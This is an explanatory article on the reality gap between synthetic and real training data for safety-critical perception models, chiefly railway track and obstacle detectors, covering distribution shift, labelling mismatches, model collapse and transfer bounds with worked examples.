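# The reality gap between synthetic and real training data in safety-critical AI

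## Synthetic training data and distribution shift

The reality gap is the difference between the artificial data used to train a machine-learning model and the real data the model receives in use. Developers of driverless trains and cars, aircraft, spacecraft and medical software all face it. Their models need thousands of training examples, each pairing an input, such as a camera image, with a label, the correct answer for that input. Real examples of dangerous situations are scarce, so developers make synthetic ones. A model can then score well on synthetic images but badly on real ones. Researchers treat this as a case of distribution shift, in which the training data and the data in use come from different probability distributions.

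### Why developers use synthetic data

Railways are a good example of the shortage. Driverless metros have run since the 1970s, mostly on closed systems where platform doors and restricted access let trains run without detecting obstacles. Conventional lines have level crossings and open platforms, so a driverless train there must detect obstacles, as Bätz, Klasek and colleagues (2026) explain in *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)*. Training a model to do this requires images of people, vehicles and fallen objects on the track ahead of a train.

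Few real images show intrusions on railway tracks. *OSDaR-AR* (Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) points out that recording requires special hardware, expensive vehicles and a stretch of public railway, and that staging an intrusion is dangerous and usually forbidden. The paper found only three sequences in which the train moves for 100 frames in OSDaR23, a public data set of camera, laser and radar recordings. Another data set does show pedestrians on the track, but often from a train that was standing still or reversing.

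Labels are the other large expense. To teach a model which parts of an image are track, an annotator has to assign every pixel to a class, which is slow and costly. A simulator already stores which object produced each pixel, so it can label the image automatically. Simulated scenes also avoid the privacy problem of recordings from stations, streets and hospitals, which contain identifiable people. Generative models protect privacy less well. *ContRail* (Alexandrescu, Petec and colleagues, 2024) notes that an image generator tends to replicate its training pictures when developers fine-tune it on a small set.

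### Simulation, altered recordings and generative models

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian et al., 2024) lists three ways to make synthetic data: simulating a scene, perturbing real data, and using generative AI.

A simulation builds the whole scene in software. The German and French railway operators Deutsche Bahn and SNCF used one in R2DATO, a European project on automated trains. *D7.3* (Neumaier, Garcia Olivares et al., 2024) describes how the team fitted a 3D model of a French train with virtual sensors and placed static obstacles in its path to represent accidents and other events too rare or dangerous to record. The team lowered the sensor resolution to save computing time and left moving objects for later. It is premature to call the output a reliable substitute for real data, as *D7.3* does, because validating it against real data is still listed as a next step.

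Some synthetic data is made by altering part of a real recording and keeping the rest. Nesti and colleagues start from OSDaR23 railway sequences, rebuild the track and platforms as simple shapes in a game engine, and move a virtual camera along the path of the real one. The engine renders an animal, a person or a boulder, and the software matches its brightness to the recording, blurs it slightly and pastes it in. This produces 18 sequences with 1,800 frames in all. Keeping the object still relative to the ground was hard. In one sequence, a reference point was on average 81 pixels from its true place when the team used the recorded train positions, and 31 pixels away after they corrected those positions to follow the rails. In another, the same correction reduced the average error only from 64 pixels to 60.

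A generative model produces new images from patterns it has learned. Alexandrescu and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture step by step, and steered it with masks that show where the rails should be. Each mask also serves as the label for the finished image. The model was first trained on 6,800 real railway images, so the method still needs real data, but less of it.

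### The track detector

Schnitzer and colleagues study a model that marks the track in camera images, from safe.trAIn, a research project on a driverless regional train. For each image, the model returns a mask, which is a grid with a 1 for every track pixel and a 0 for every other pixel.

If $x$ is an image and $y$ is its correct mask, a distribution $P(x,y)$ assigns a probability to every combination of the two. It determines which scenes occur, how often, and which mask is correct for each. *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (Jin and Rinard, 2020) calls such a distribution a domain. The source domain $P_S$ supplies the training examples, and the target domain $P_T$ supplies the inputs the system receives in use. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that have nonzero probability under it. If the simulator never renders snow, a real image of a snow-covered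 track lies outside the support of the source.

A loss function $\ell$ scores how wrong a predicted mask is. The expected error, or risk, of a model $h$ in a domain $P$ is its average loss over that domain:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big]$$

Training picks the model with the lowest average loss on $n$ examples from the source. As $n$ grows, it approaches the best available model for $P_S$. Passengers' safety, however, depends on the risk in the target domain, $R_{P_T}(h)$. Low source risk carries over to the target if the two domains are close enough, in a sense that transfer theorems make precise. If they are far apart, it may still carry over, but there is no such guarantee. Rendering another million images from the same simulator therefore improves the estimate of source risk without narrowing the reality gap.

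The usual score for the track detector is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For one class, if $Y$ is the set of pixels that truly belong to it and $\hat{Y}$ the set the model assigned to it,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|Y\cap \hat{Y}|}{|Y\cup \hat{Y}|}$$

and mIoU is the mean over the classes, here track and background. Simply counting correct pixels would mislead. In the images that Alexandrescu and colleagues used, background pixels outnumber rail pixels by 37 to 1, so a model that marks no rail at all gets 97% of the pixels right. Its IoU for rail is 0. Now suppose an image has 1,000 track pixels and 37,000 others, and the model marks 900 pixels, of which 800 are correct. The intersection is 800, the union is 1,100, and the IoU for track is 0.73. For the background it is 0.99, which lifts the mean to 0.86. A high mIoU can thus hide a mediocre track mask, and the figure for the track alone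 deserves a look.

Alexandrescu and colleagues used this score to compare models on the same 500 real images. Training on 3,000 real images gave an mIoU of 78.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, and training on 3,000 generated counterparts gave 78.3, a difference smaller than the spread between repeated runs. The result is encouraging, but it is little evidence that generated images would work as well for a project that has no real images to train a generator on.

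### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(x,y)=P(y\mid x)\,P(x)=P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$, and the source and target can differ in any of these factors.

In covariate shift the inputs have a different distribution, but the correct label for a given input stays the same:

$$P_S(x)\neq P_T(x),\qquad P_S(y\mid x)=P_T(y\mid x)$$

Suppose the simulator renders mostly dry days and the real railway line runs through rain and fog. The correct mask for any particular image is the same in both domains, but the model has trained on few images like those it now receives. For images outside the support of the source distribution, this equality doesn't help, because no training example shows what the correct mask looks like.

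Label shift changes how often each class occurs, while each class keeps its appearance:

$$P_S(y)\neq P_T(y),\qquad P_S(x\mid y)=P_T(x\mid y)$$

The clearest railway case is a model that accompanies the track detector and decides whether an image contains an obstacle. Suppose obstacles look exactly the same in simulation and on the real line, but they appear in half of the model's synthetic images and only one in 10,000 real ones. Suppose also that the model raises an alarm for 99% of images with an obstacle and 1% of those without. Then 99% of its alarms are correct in the synthetic test, but only about 1% are correct on the real line, because obstacles are so much rarer there.

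Concept shift means that the same input has a different correct label, or different label probabilities:

$$P_S(y\mid x)\neq P_T(y\mid x)$$

Differences in labelling conventions easily produce this, even for something as solid as a rail. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of two annotators, one of whom marks only the metal rails while the other includes the whole track structure. Bätz and colleagues have their annotators trace the outer edge of each rail head and continue the line behind an obstruction wherever they can reliably infer its course. A simulator that labels only visible surfaces would end the line at the obstruction. A model could learn the simulator's convention perfectly and still score worse on every real image where annotators continued the line, and better graphics would not fix this.

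The categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in class frequencies also changes $P(y\mid x)$ for ambiguous images, such as a dark shape in fog that could be a boulder or a shadow. In these cases, label shift also causes concept shift. The distinction is still useful because developers can look for covariate shift with unlabelled recordings, but they need labelled real images to find conflicting labelling conventions.

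### The term "reality gap"

The phrase "reality gap" comes from evolutionary robotics, in which a program created a population of small neural networks to control a robot, scored each one on a task, and recombined and mutated the better ones over many generations. Running every trial on a physical robot would have taken too long. In *Issues in Evolutionary Robotics*, Harvey, Husbands and Cliff (1992) accepted simulation as a short-term measure, provided that researchers regularly checked it against the robot, based it on careful measurements and added noise at all levels. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more pessimistic, writing the same year that it was "a near certainty" that programs which worked in simulation would fail on real robots.

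In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested how noise in a simulation affects the transfer of controllers to a real robot. They simulated the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 cm across, and evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for seeking light. The simulated sensors and motors had no noise, the amount measured on the real robot, or twice that amount. After five runs in each condition, they loaded the controllers onto the robot and rated out of 10 how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

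| Task | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and there were few runs, but two of the failures show how selection rewarded strategies that depended on a peculiarity of the simulator. One controller from the noiseless simulation followed a circuit of the arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot's turns varied slightly, so it left the circuit and hit things on the side the controller could not sense. A controller from the double-noise simulation moved towards the light only when noise raised both sensor readings together, so the real robot jittered from side to side and made little progress.

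Later papers extended the term to learned perception. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) still concerns robot controllers and defines the gap as the difference in performance between the simulation and the real device. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017) applies the term to deep networks that learn from simulated images, and *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data* (2018) to object detection. Jin and Rinard (2020) describe the reality gap as the domain shift between synthetic and real data. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) also class it as an instance of domain shift, and suggest that detectors may rely on artefacts of synthetic images much as the Khepera controllers relied on noise.

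The term "reality gap" has come to mean both a difference between distributions and a loss of performance. It is clearer to use "reality gap" only for the difference between distributions and to call the difference between a model's synthetic and real scores the "performance gap". Either can be large while the other is small. Rendered ballast may look nothing like real ballast without making the predicted track mask less accurate, and a model can score equally well on synthetic data and on a real test set with no difficult scenes, even when the distributions differ seriously. Schnitzer and colleagues frame the problem in terms of distributions, with the synthetic data set $D_{synth}$ as the source and the real data set $D_{real}$ as the target. Both are finite samples, and $D_{real}$ represents the railway only as well as the recordings cover it.

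### Why a small average loss can matter

Average accuracy is the wrong measure for a safety function because it can hide rare failures that cause serious harm. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) recommends dividing a task into scenarios and training for low risk, meaning harm multiplied by probability, across a range of assumptions about how often each scenario occurs. Suppose the track detector fails completely when the train leaves a tunnel into low sun, and that this happens in one image in 1,000. If its score in those images falls from 0.90 to 0, the overall mean drops by only 0.0009, which is easy to miss in a table of results. Yet if the train uses the mask to decide where an obstacle would be in its way, it may miss a person on the line. Developers also use synthetic data for the very scenarios in which they have few real images to test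 the result.

The operational design domain (ODD) specifies the conditions in which a system is meant to work. In *safe.trAIn*, a project description from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, the regional train's ODD covers its surroundings, the people and other systems that interact with it, and operational and weather conditions.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence and explicit assumptions. In the safe.trAIn process, an independent assessor must accept the safety case before the train goes into operation.

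For a model trained on synthetic data, that argument has to cover the reality gap throughout the ODD. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) reports that the safe.trAIn project had a theoretical argument for handling the gap, and that the literature offered ways to measure it. But the project could not demonstrate that the problem was absent, and Zeller and Schnitzer knew of no publication that had done so.

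## What differs between synthetic and real data

The reality gap has many causes, and they change different parts of the joint distribution $P(x,y)$. Prabhu, Acuna and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Sim2Real gap with CARE*, separate some of them for object detectors, which are models that draw a box around each object in an image and name its class. If $C$ stands for the classes and $B$ for the boxes, then

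$$P(x,B,C)=P(C)\,P(B\mid C)\,P(x\mid B,C)$$

Here $P(C)$ is how often each class occurs, $P(B\mid C)$ is the position and size of its objects in the image, and $P(x\mid B,C)$ is how the image looks once the objects are in place. Prabhu and colleagues call differences in $P(x\mid B,C)$ the appearance gap, and differences in $P(C)$ and $P(B\mid C)$ the content gap. For a system that also moves a vehicle, synthetic and real data also differ in how people behave and how the vehicle responds. Synthetic labels can also differ from real ones, even when they are accurate to the pixel.

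### Appearance and sensors

Simulated surfaces tend to be too uniform. According to research reviewed by Hofmeijer and colleagues, synthetic images vary less than real ones in their finest detail, probably because their textures are less varied. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) add that generic materials do not reflect light as real surfaces do. These differences change $P(x\mid y)$, and with it $P(x)$. A rendered rail without rust or grease is still a rail, so the correct mask for any given image stays the same. Most differences in appearance are therefore covariate shift.

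Sensors add differences of their own, which Aljalbout and colleagues express as a perception gap:

$$G_{\text{perc}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim S_r}\Big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\big\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $s$ is the physical state of a real scene, $O(\cdot\mid s)$ is the distribution of sensor readings in that state, and $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are. Even a perfect 3D model of a railway line would leave a gap if the simulated camera behaved differently from the real one.

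Many fast simulators treat the camera as an ideal pinhole, so they leave out lens flare, colour fringes and the skew that appears when a sensor reads out a moving scene line by line. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, is hard to imitate because the beam widens as it travels and the strength of its echo depends on the material and the angle. Radar waves can bounce off a wall before they return, which creates a ghost object where there is nothing. Real sensor noise varies with temperature, motion and lighting, and the error at one moment is related to the error at the next. Many simulators instead add Gaussian noise with a fixed variance.

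Sensor differences can cause concept shift as well as covariate shift. Suppose a simulated lidar always receives an echo from a solid object, so an empty patch in the scan means that nothing is there. On a real line, the patch may also be a person in a dark, wet coat that reflected too little light. The same input therefore has a different probability of containing a person in simulation than in reality, which is concept shift. A model that learned the simulator's rule would confidently treat the patch as empty even when a person was there.

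### Scene content

A simulator's designer decides what appears in a scene and how often. These choices set $P(C)$ and $P(B\mid C)$, so for an object detector, a mismatch with real data in either distribution is label shift. When the mismatched feature is not part of a model's label, as with rain in the track detector's images, the mismatch is covariate shift.

The size of the content gap is hard to measure from the data. Synscapes is a set of 25,000 rendered street images designed to resemble Cityscapes, a set of real images from 50 cities. *Transferring Labels to Solve Annotation Mismatches Across Object Detection Datasets* (Liao, Acuna et al., 2024) reports that Synscapes has 46 labelled objects per image and Cityscapes has 18. The rendered streets may be more crowded, but Synscapes also labels objects that human annotators would skip, such as a half-hidden car, so the counts alone can't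 separate a difference in content from a difference in labelling.

### Behaviour and physical dynamics

Simulated people usually follow set patterns of motion and react in basic ways. For a model that labels single images, this affects only which poses and positions it sees, so it is covariate shift. For a model that predicts where a person will go next, the future path is the label. If every simulated person at a platform edge steps back when a train approaches, the model learns that people always do. Real people sometimes don't, so the same image has different label probabilities in synthetic and real data.

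The physics of the vehicle can also differ. Aljalbout and colleagues list simplified friction and contact, wear that changes a machine over time, and motors that respond instantly in simulation but with a lag in reality. They define a dynamics gap much like the perception gap, but it compares the states that follow a given state and action.

In an example with invented numbers, a train travels at 20 metres per second. Its stopping distance is $v^2/2a$, where $v$ is its speed and $a$ is its constant deceleration. The train stops in 200 metres if it decelerates at 1.0 m/s², as in the simulator, but needs 286 metres if wet leaves reduce the deceleration to 0.7 m/s². If the camera shows a person 250 metres ahead, the simulated train can travel another 50 metres before braking, while the train on the real line is already too close to stop in time. The correct action for the same image therefore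 differs between the simulator and the real line, even though the image is realistic.

Researchers know much more about what the differences are than about which ones matter. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) maps 235 studies that measure or reduce the gap. Only 61 of them reported metrics from more than one of four categories: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Even those metrics do not show that a particular difference caused a particular test result, so a developer may fix the most visible difference when it is harmless.

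### Exact labels and human labels

A simulator labels every pixel exactly, whereas human annotators follow rules that make the work manageable. Cityscapes' *Dataset overview* states that labelled foreground objects must not have holes. If sky shows between the leaves of a tree, annotators label the whole area as tree, and they label a transparent car window as car. A renderer would label the visible sky as sky, so the same image would get two different masks, an example of concept shift.

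Labeling differences lower scores most for thin objects. Suppose a distant rail is 6 pixels wide and annotators draw it one pixel wider on each side. A model that reproduces the simulator's mask perfectly then has an intersection over union of only 6/8, or 0.75, on the human labels. For an object 100 pixels wide, the same extra pixel on each side gives 100/102, or 0.98. Training on more simulator images would bring the model's score on the rail closer to 0.75 but not above it.

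Liao and colleagues describe the problem using two labelling functions, $g_{\text{src}}$ and $g_{\text{tgt}}$, which assign different labels to the same image. Synscapes has exact bounding boxes even for objects that are far away or almost entirely hidden. A detector trained on such boxes learns to report objects on very slight evidence, and Liao and colleagues warn that it can hallucinate them. On a railway, a hallucinated object could cause unnecessary emergency braking.

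Real data sets also differ from each other in what they label. The labels in Waymo's driving data set leave out bicycles parked beside the road, whereas those in nuImages, another set of real street images, include them. When Liao and colleagues had experts relabel 150 nuImages pictures by Waymo's rules, the number of cyclist boxes fell from 1.42 per image to 0.14. Mismatched labels are thus a general problem of combining data sets, even when all the data is real.

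There is some evidence that mismatched labels modestly reduce detection accuracy. Liao and colleagues converted Synscapes labels to the Cityscapes style and trained three detectors on the two sets together. The detectors scored about 1 to 2.4 points higher in mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100, than when trained with the original labels. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025), which uses a different method to convert labels between road data sets, reports gains of up to 4.8 points over its baselines.

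A simulator's labels can be more useful than a human annotator's. If a train's software has to account for a person hidden behind a signal cabinet, for example, the simulator can label that person even if an annotator would leave them out. A low score against human labels would then partly reflect how the test set was labelled. Developers have to decide which labelling rule the safety function needs before they can call either set of labels wrong.

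### Images generated from masks

Generated images bring a different labelling problem. With real data, an annotator looks at the image and draws the mask. A generator such as the railway model in the previous section starts with the mask and draws an image to fit it, so fine structures in the image often do not line up with the mask (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Do We Need Perfect Data?*). Kim, Lee and colleagues found that models trained on such images made more errors at object boundaries than inside objects, especially in bad weather and at night. Boundaries are difficult in real images as well, so misalignment may not explain all of these errors. In their example images, a model that gave boundary pixels five times the usual weight outlined objects better despite the misalignment, so generated data with slightly shifted edges is evidently still useful.

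Generated images can also lack details. A mask that marks an area as road does not specify where the lane markings run. *AtteConDA* (2026) describes earlier generators that left out lane markers, broke up road markings and distorted vehicles. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) lists other failures, including pedestrians that did not match the requested conditions and scenes with tornadoes on top of cars.

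The generator could depart from the mask in two ways that would harm the track detector's companion model, which detects obstacles. If the mask specifies a person and the generator draws only ballast, the model learns to classify ballast as people and will raise false alarms. If the generator adds a person whom the mask did not specify, that person is labelled as background, and the model learns to ignore people, which is the more dangerous error. Both are concept shift, because the training label for the image differs from the correct one. If these errors are rare and random, a large data set may average them out. But if the generator omits small, distant people more often than large ones, adding more of its images will reinforce the error.

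### Conditions that nobody simulated

Simulators contain only what their developers put in them and whatever results from combining those things. Anything else that occurs in the real world is missing from the synthetic data. Hofmeijer and colleagues note that some real variation may be inherently unpredictable, in which case developers cannot model it explicitly and may be unable to close the gap fully.

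A model may still handle an unfamiliar input correctly. A detector that has never seen a fallen wind turbine blade may well recognise one as an obstacle because it is large and lies across the track. But the synthetic data gives no evidence of whether it will. The model's error on such inputs could be 0% or 100% without changing its synthetic score, which is why transfer theorems need an assumption about support.

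Real test sets have missing conditions too. Cityscapes, for instance, has no images from winter or from night-time.

### Generators trained on generated data

Support can also shrink when developers train a generator on the output of an earlier one. Suppose a rare case has probability $p$ and the new generator learns from $n$ independent samples. The chance that none of them contains the case is

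$$(1-p)^n$$

A case that occurs once in 1,000 images has about a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 1,000 images. If it is absent, a generator trained on that set has no example to learn from and is unlikely to produce the case, so the next generator, trained on the first one's output, is unlikely to see it either. Common cases hardly ever disappear this way. The loss falls on rare cases, which are often the reason for making synthetic data.

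Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that training indiscriminately on generated content causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original distribution disappear. Researchers call this model collapse.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, trained language models on radiology reports, then trained each new generation only on reports written by the previous one. By the fourth generation, masses, nodules and fractures had vanished from the sampled reports, while common findings such as pneumonia remained. The models also grew more confident in synthetic text and worse at predicting real text, so developers who tested them only on generated reports would have seen an apparent improvement. Each generation started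 from the same original model, so the decline came from the data and not from accumulated training.

Training only on generated data is the harshest case, and most later work examines training on a mix of generated and real data. He and colleagues found that generating more synthetic reports did not prevent collapse, but that adding real reports and filtering for quality preserved diversity. In a test on a simple mathematical distribution, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that the distribution stayed stable when 90% of the data in each round was fresh and real. Adding generated data to the original real data, without discarding any, has also been stable in the long run, according to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026). For fitting a Gaussian distribution, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*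 (2026) gives a criterion for avoiding collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

Researchers disagree about whether mixing real and synthetic data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one analysis in which collapse persists despite mixing, and another in which keeping all the data only delays it. The disagreement partly reflects different mathematical settings and definitions of collapse, so a figure such as 90% doesn't carry over to a generator of railway images.

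Counting rare examples is also a poor safeguard. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, retrained an image generator for six rounds on real and generated pictures of clothing, with noise added to some of the generated ones. A classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had led the classifier to label other items as bags and had made the actual bags less typical. A railway developer who only counted "person on track" images could miss the same kind of decline. Mixing in real data restores only the cases that the real recordings contain.

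### When a system's actions change its inputs

So far the target distribution has been fixed, as if someone else drove the train and the model only watched. In closed-loop use, the system's output affects the vehicle, and the vehicle's movement affects the next input. Let $z_t$ be the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $\pi$ the rule that chooses an action from the latest observation. The probability of a whole journey $\tau$ is then

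$$p(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_t O(z_t\mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid z_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where $T$ gives the next state. Because $\pi$ is part of the product, two systems on the same railway line receive different distributions of images. Replacing the simulator's $O$ and $T$ with the real ones changes the observations at every step, and the changes can build up. If a system had a 1% chance at each step of entering a situation unlike its training data, and no way back, it would have a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps.

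Feedback can also help a system recover from errors. A train's detector that misses a person in one image can still detect them in the next, when they appear larger, and a car that drifts slightly can steer back. Aljalbout and colleagues stress that a system can transfer successfully from an inexact simulator if it is robust to the differences from reality. Trains have an advantage because rails fix their path, so the system can affect what the camera records only by changing the train's speed.

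However, an error in speed alone can cause problems. In the braking example, the simulated train always stops at least a few metres before the person, so the synthetic data contains no image of a person closer than that. On slippery rails, the real train keeps moving and records such images. Because of the error in the simulated dynamics, these images fall outside the support of the training data, when correct detection matters most.

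Recorded test data cannot fully reveal this, because a recording shows what happened after the original driver's actions, not the system's. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite several studies in which fixed-input and closed-loop tests gave different results about which inputs cause failures.

### A worked example

Suppose the track detector trains on 10,000 synthetic images. Fog appears in 30% of them but in only 1% of images in service. The simulator lacks one trackside object, a metal cable trough whose edge looks like a rail. The trough appears in 0.1% of images in service, always in clear weather. The table gives the share of images in which the mask is badly wrong, for this model and for one trained on 100,000 images from the same simulator. All the numbers are invented.

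| Condition | Share of synthetic images | Share of images in service | Error, 10,000 training images | Error, 100,000 training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, no trough | 70% | 98.9% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, no trough | 30% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Clear, with trough | 0% | 0.1% | 60% | 60% |
| Average on synthetic images | | | 2.2% | 0.95% |
| Average in service | | | 1.10% | 0.57% |

The excess of fog is covariate shift, since the correct mask for a foggy image is the same in both domains. If the model's task were to report fog, fog would be the label and the mismatch would be label shift. The extra fog makes the synthetic test harder than real service, so the first model's average error in service is half that in simulation. More synthetic data helps here even though the proportion of fog stays wrong, because every new batch contains both foggy and clear images.

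The trough is also a case of covariate shift, but with missing support, meaning that the simulator never generates one. Ten times as many images from the same simulator would still include no trough, so the example keeps the error rate for it at 60%. As the other errors shrink, the trough's share of all errors in service rises from about 5% to 10%. The overall average still improves, and the developer could not detect the problem from the synthetic score.

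The density ratio is how much more likely an input is under the real distribution than under the synthetic one. It is 0.01/0.30, or 1/30, for fog and 0.989/0.70, or about 1.4, for clear images without a trough. A developer could use these ratios as weights to correct the proportions. The ratio for the trough is 0.001/0, which is undefined, and there are no synthetic images of it to reweight. The developer has to add a different kind of data, such as a 3D model of the trough or photographs of a real one, and must first know that the trough exists.

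## When training on synthetic data is guaranteed to transfer

A developer can correct for a simulator that renders too much fog, but not for one that never renders a cable trough. Similarly, in theorems about transfer, inputs that are rare in the source domain only slow learning, but if inputs are missing from it, there may be no useful limit on the error on real data. Most of these theorems concern binary classifiers, so the obstacle detector is an easier example here than the track detector.

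### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, synthetic data can stand in for real data if each example has the right weight. Let $p_S(x)$ and $p_T(x)$ be the densities of synthetic and real inputs, and let $\ell_h(x)$ be the average loss of model $h$ on input $x$ over the possible labels. The label probabilities for $x$ are the same in both domains, so $\ell_h(x)$ is too. Writing $R_S$ and $R_T$ for the risks in the two domains,

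$$R_T(h)=\int \ell_h(x)\,p_T(x)\,dx=\int \ell_h(x)\,\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,p_S(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_S}\big[w(x)\,\ell_h(x)\big]$$

where $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$ is the density ratio. The last expression is an average over synthetic data in which each example counts $w(x)$ times. A developer who knows the weights can therefore estimate the real error without a single real label. In practice the weights are unknown, and estimating them takes unlabelled real images.

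The same weights can be used in training. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that with enough data these weights are the best choice when the model is too simple to represent the true rule, because such a model must make errors somewhere and the weights shift them towards inputs that are rare in reality. If the model can represent the true rule, unweighted training is best. Large neural networks are flexible, so weights may matter less for training them than for estimating their error.

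In the fog example from the previous section, the smaller model was wrong on 1% of clear images and 5% of foggy ones. With weights of about 1.4 and 1/30, the synthetic test gives an estimated real error of 1.04%. The actual error in service was 1.10%, and the missing 0.06 points came from the cable trough. The derivation shows why. Its middle step multiplies and divides by $p_S(x)$, which is impossible where $p_S(x)=0$, so the weighted average leaves out every real input that the simulator cannot produce:

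$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_S}\big[w(x)\,\ell_h(x)\big]=R_T(h)-\int_{p_S(x)=0}\ell_h(x)\,p_T(x)\,dx$$

In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give sufficient support as the condition for weighting, meaning that for some $\epsilon>0$, $p_S(x)\geq\epsilon$ for every input $x$ in the real support. They add that overlap becomes less likely as the number of input dimensions grows, and a camera image has millions of pixel values.

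If $\epsilon$ is positive but tiny, the weighted estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the simulator renders fog in 1% of images and the real line has fog 30% of the time. Each foggy image then has a weight of 30. In a set of 10,000 synthetic images, only about 100 are foggy, and the estimate of the model's performance in fog depends entirely on them. A common rule of thumb is that $n$ weighted examples are worth about $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ unweighted ones, which here is about 1,050.

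The weights can grow without limit even when both domains have the same support. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which synthetic inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and real inputs have density $-\log x$, so the density ratio goes to infinity as $x$ approaches 0. *Stable Causal Estimation with Optimal Transport* (2026) treats a ratio that is finite but unbounded and a ratio that is undefined as separate failures of overlap. The distinction is useful because statistical methods can limit the damage only when the ratio is finite.

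One such method raises the weights to a power that moves them closer to 1. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), this reduces the variance but also corrects less of the shift, and the best compromise depends on unknown features of the problem. Liu and colleagues instead compare the real density with a mixture of the real and synthetic densities. If the mixture is half and half, the ratio never exceeds 2, which makes it easier to estimate. They then cap the estimate and convert it back into an ordinary weight. The ratio to the mixture is finite even for the cable trough, but there is still no labelled image of a trough to apply it to.

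### An upper bound on the real error

Where weighting fails, a developer can still look for an upper limit on the real error. The standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of models, such as all networks with a given architecture. Then for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

$$R_T(h)\;\leq\;R_S(h)+D+\lambda$$

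Developers can measure the synthetic error $R_S(h)$ as precisely as they like by generating more test images.

The divergence term $D$ compares how often two models disagree in each domain:

$$D=\sup_{h,\,h'}\Big|\Pr\nolimits_T[h\neq h']-\Pr\nolimits_S[h\neq h']\Big|$$

Here $\Pr_S$ and $\Pr_T$ are probabilities over synthetic and real images, and $D$ is the largest change for any pair of models in $\mathcal{H}$.

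If two models in the class disagree on 5% of synthetic images and 12% of real ones, and no other pair's disagreement rate differs more between the two domains, the term is 0.07. Differences between the domains don't count toward the term if they can't affect the predictions of any model in the class. The term also doesn't depend on labels, so a developer can approximate it by training a domain classifier on unlabelled images.

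The last term is the combined error of the best joint model, the single model with the lowest total error across both domains:

$$\lambda=\min_{h\in\mathcal{H}}\big[R_S(h)+R_T(h)\big]$$

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint model. When $h$ is wrong about a real image, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two models disagree, so $R_T(h)\leq R_T(h^*)+\Pr_T[h\neq h^*]$. The rate of disagreement on real images exceeds the rate on synthetic images by at most the divergence term. On a synthetic image, the models can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so $\Pr_S[h\neq h^*]\leq R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)$. Combining these three inequalities gives the bound. If the obstacle detector has a synthetic error of 2%, the divergence term is 7%, and the best joint model is wrong on 1% of synthetic and 2% of real images, then the detector's error on real images is at most 12% and may be much lower.

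Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ without real labels, because it contains the real error $R_T(h^*)$. Researchers usually assume it is small because some model, like a person, should recognise an obstacle in both kinds of image. That is reasonable when the labelling rules match and the class of models is flexible. But a flexible class makes the divergence term larger. If the class contains two models that agree on every synthetic image and disagree on every real one, the term equals 1, and the upper bound on the real error is at least 100%, which any model satisfies.

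An example from Johansson and colleagues adapts easily to the railway. Suppose half the images in each domain contain an obstacle. In the simulator, every image with an obstacle is sunny and every image without one is dull, while on the real line the reverse is true. A model that uses only the weather classifies every synthetic image correctly and every real one incorrectly, whereas a model that uses only the track is correct in both domains.

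When the bound is applied to each kind of model separately, the divergence is zero for weather-based models because half the images in each domain are sunny. It is also zero for track-based models because half the images in each domain contain an obstacle. The best model of each kind has zero synthetic error, so the bounds differ only in $\lambda$, which is 1 for the weather-based models and 0 for the track-based ones. From unlabelled recordings, a developer could tell that the two best models disagree about every real image, but not which one to trust.

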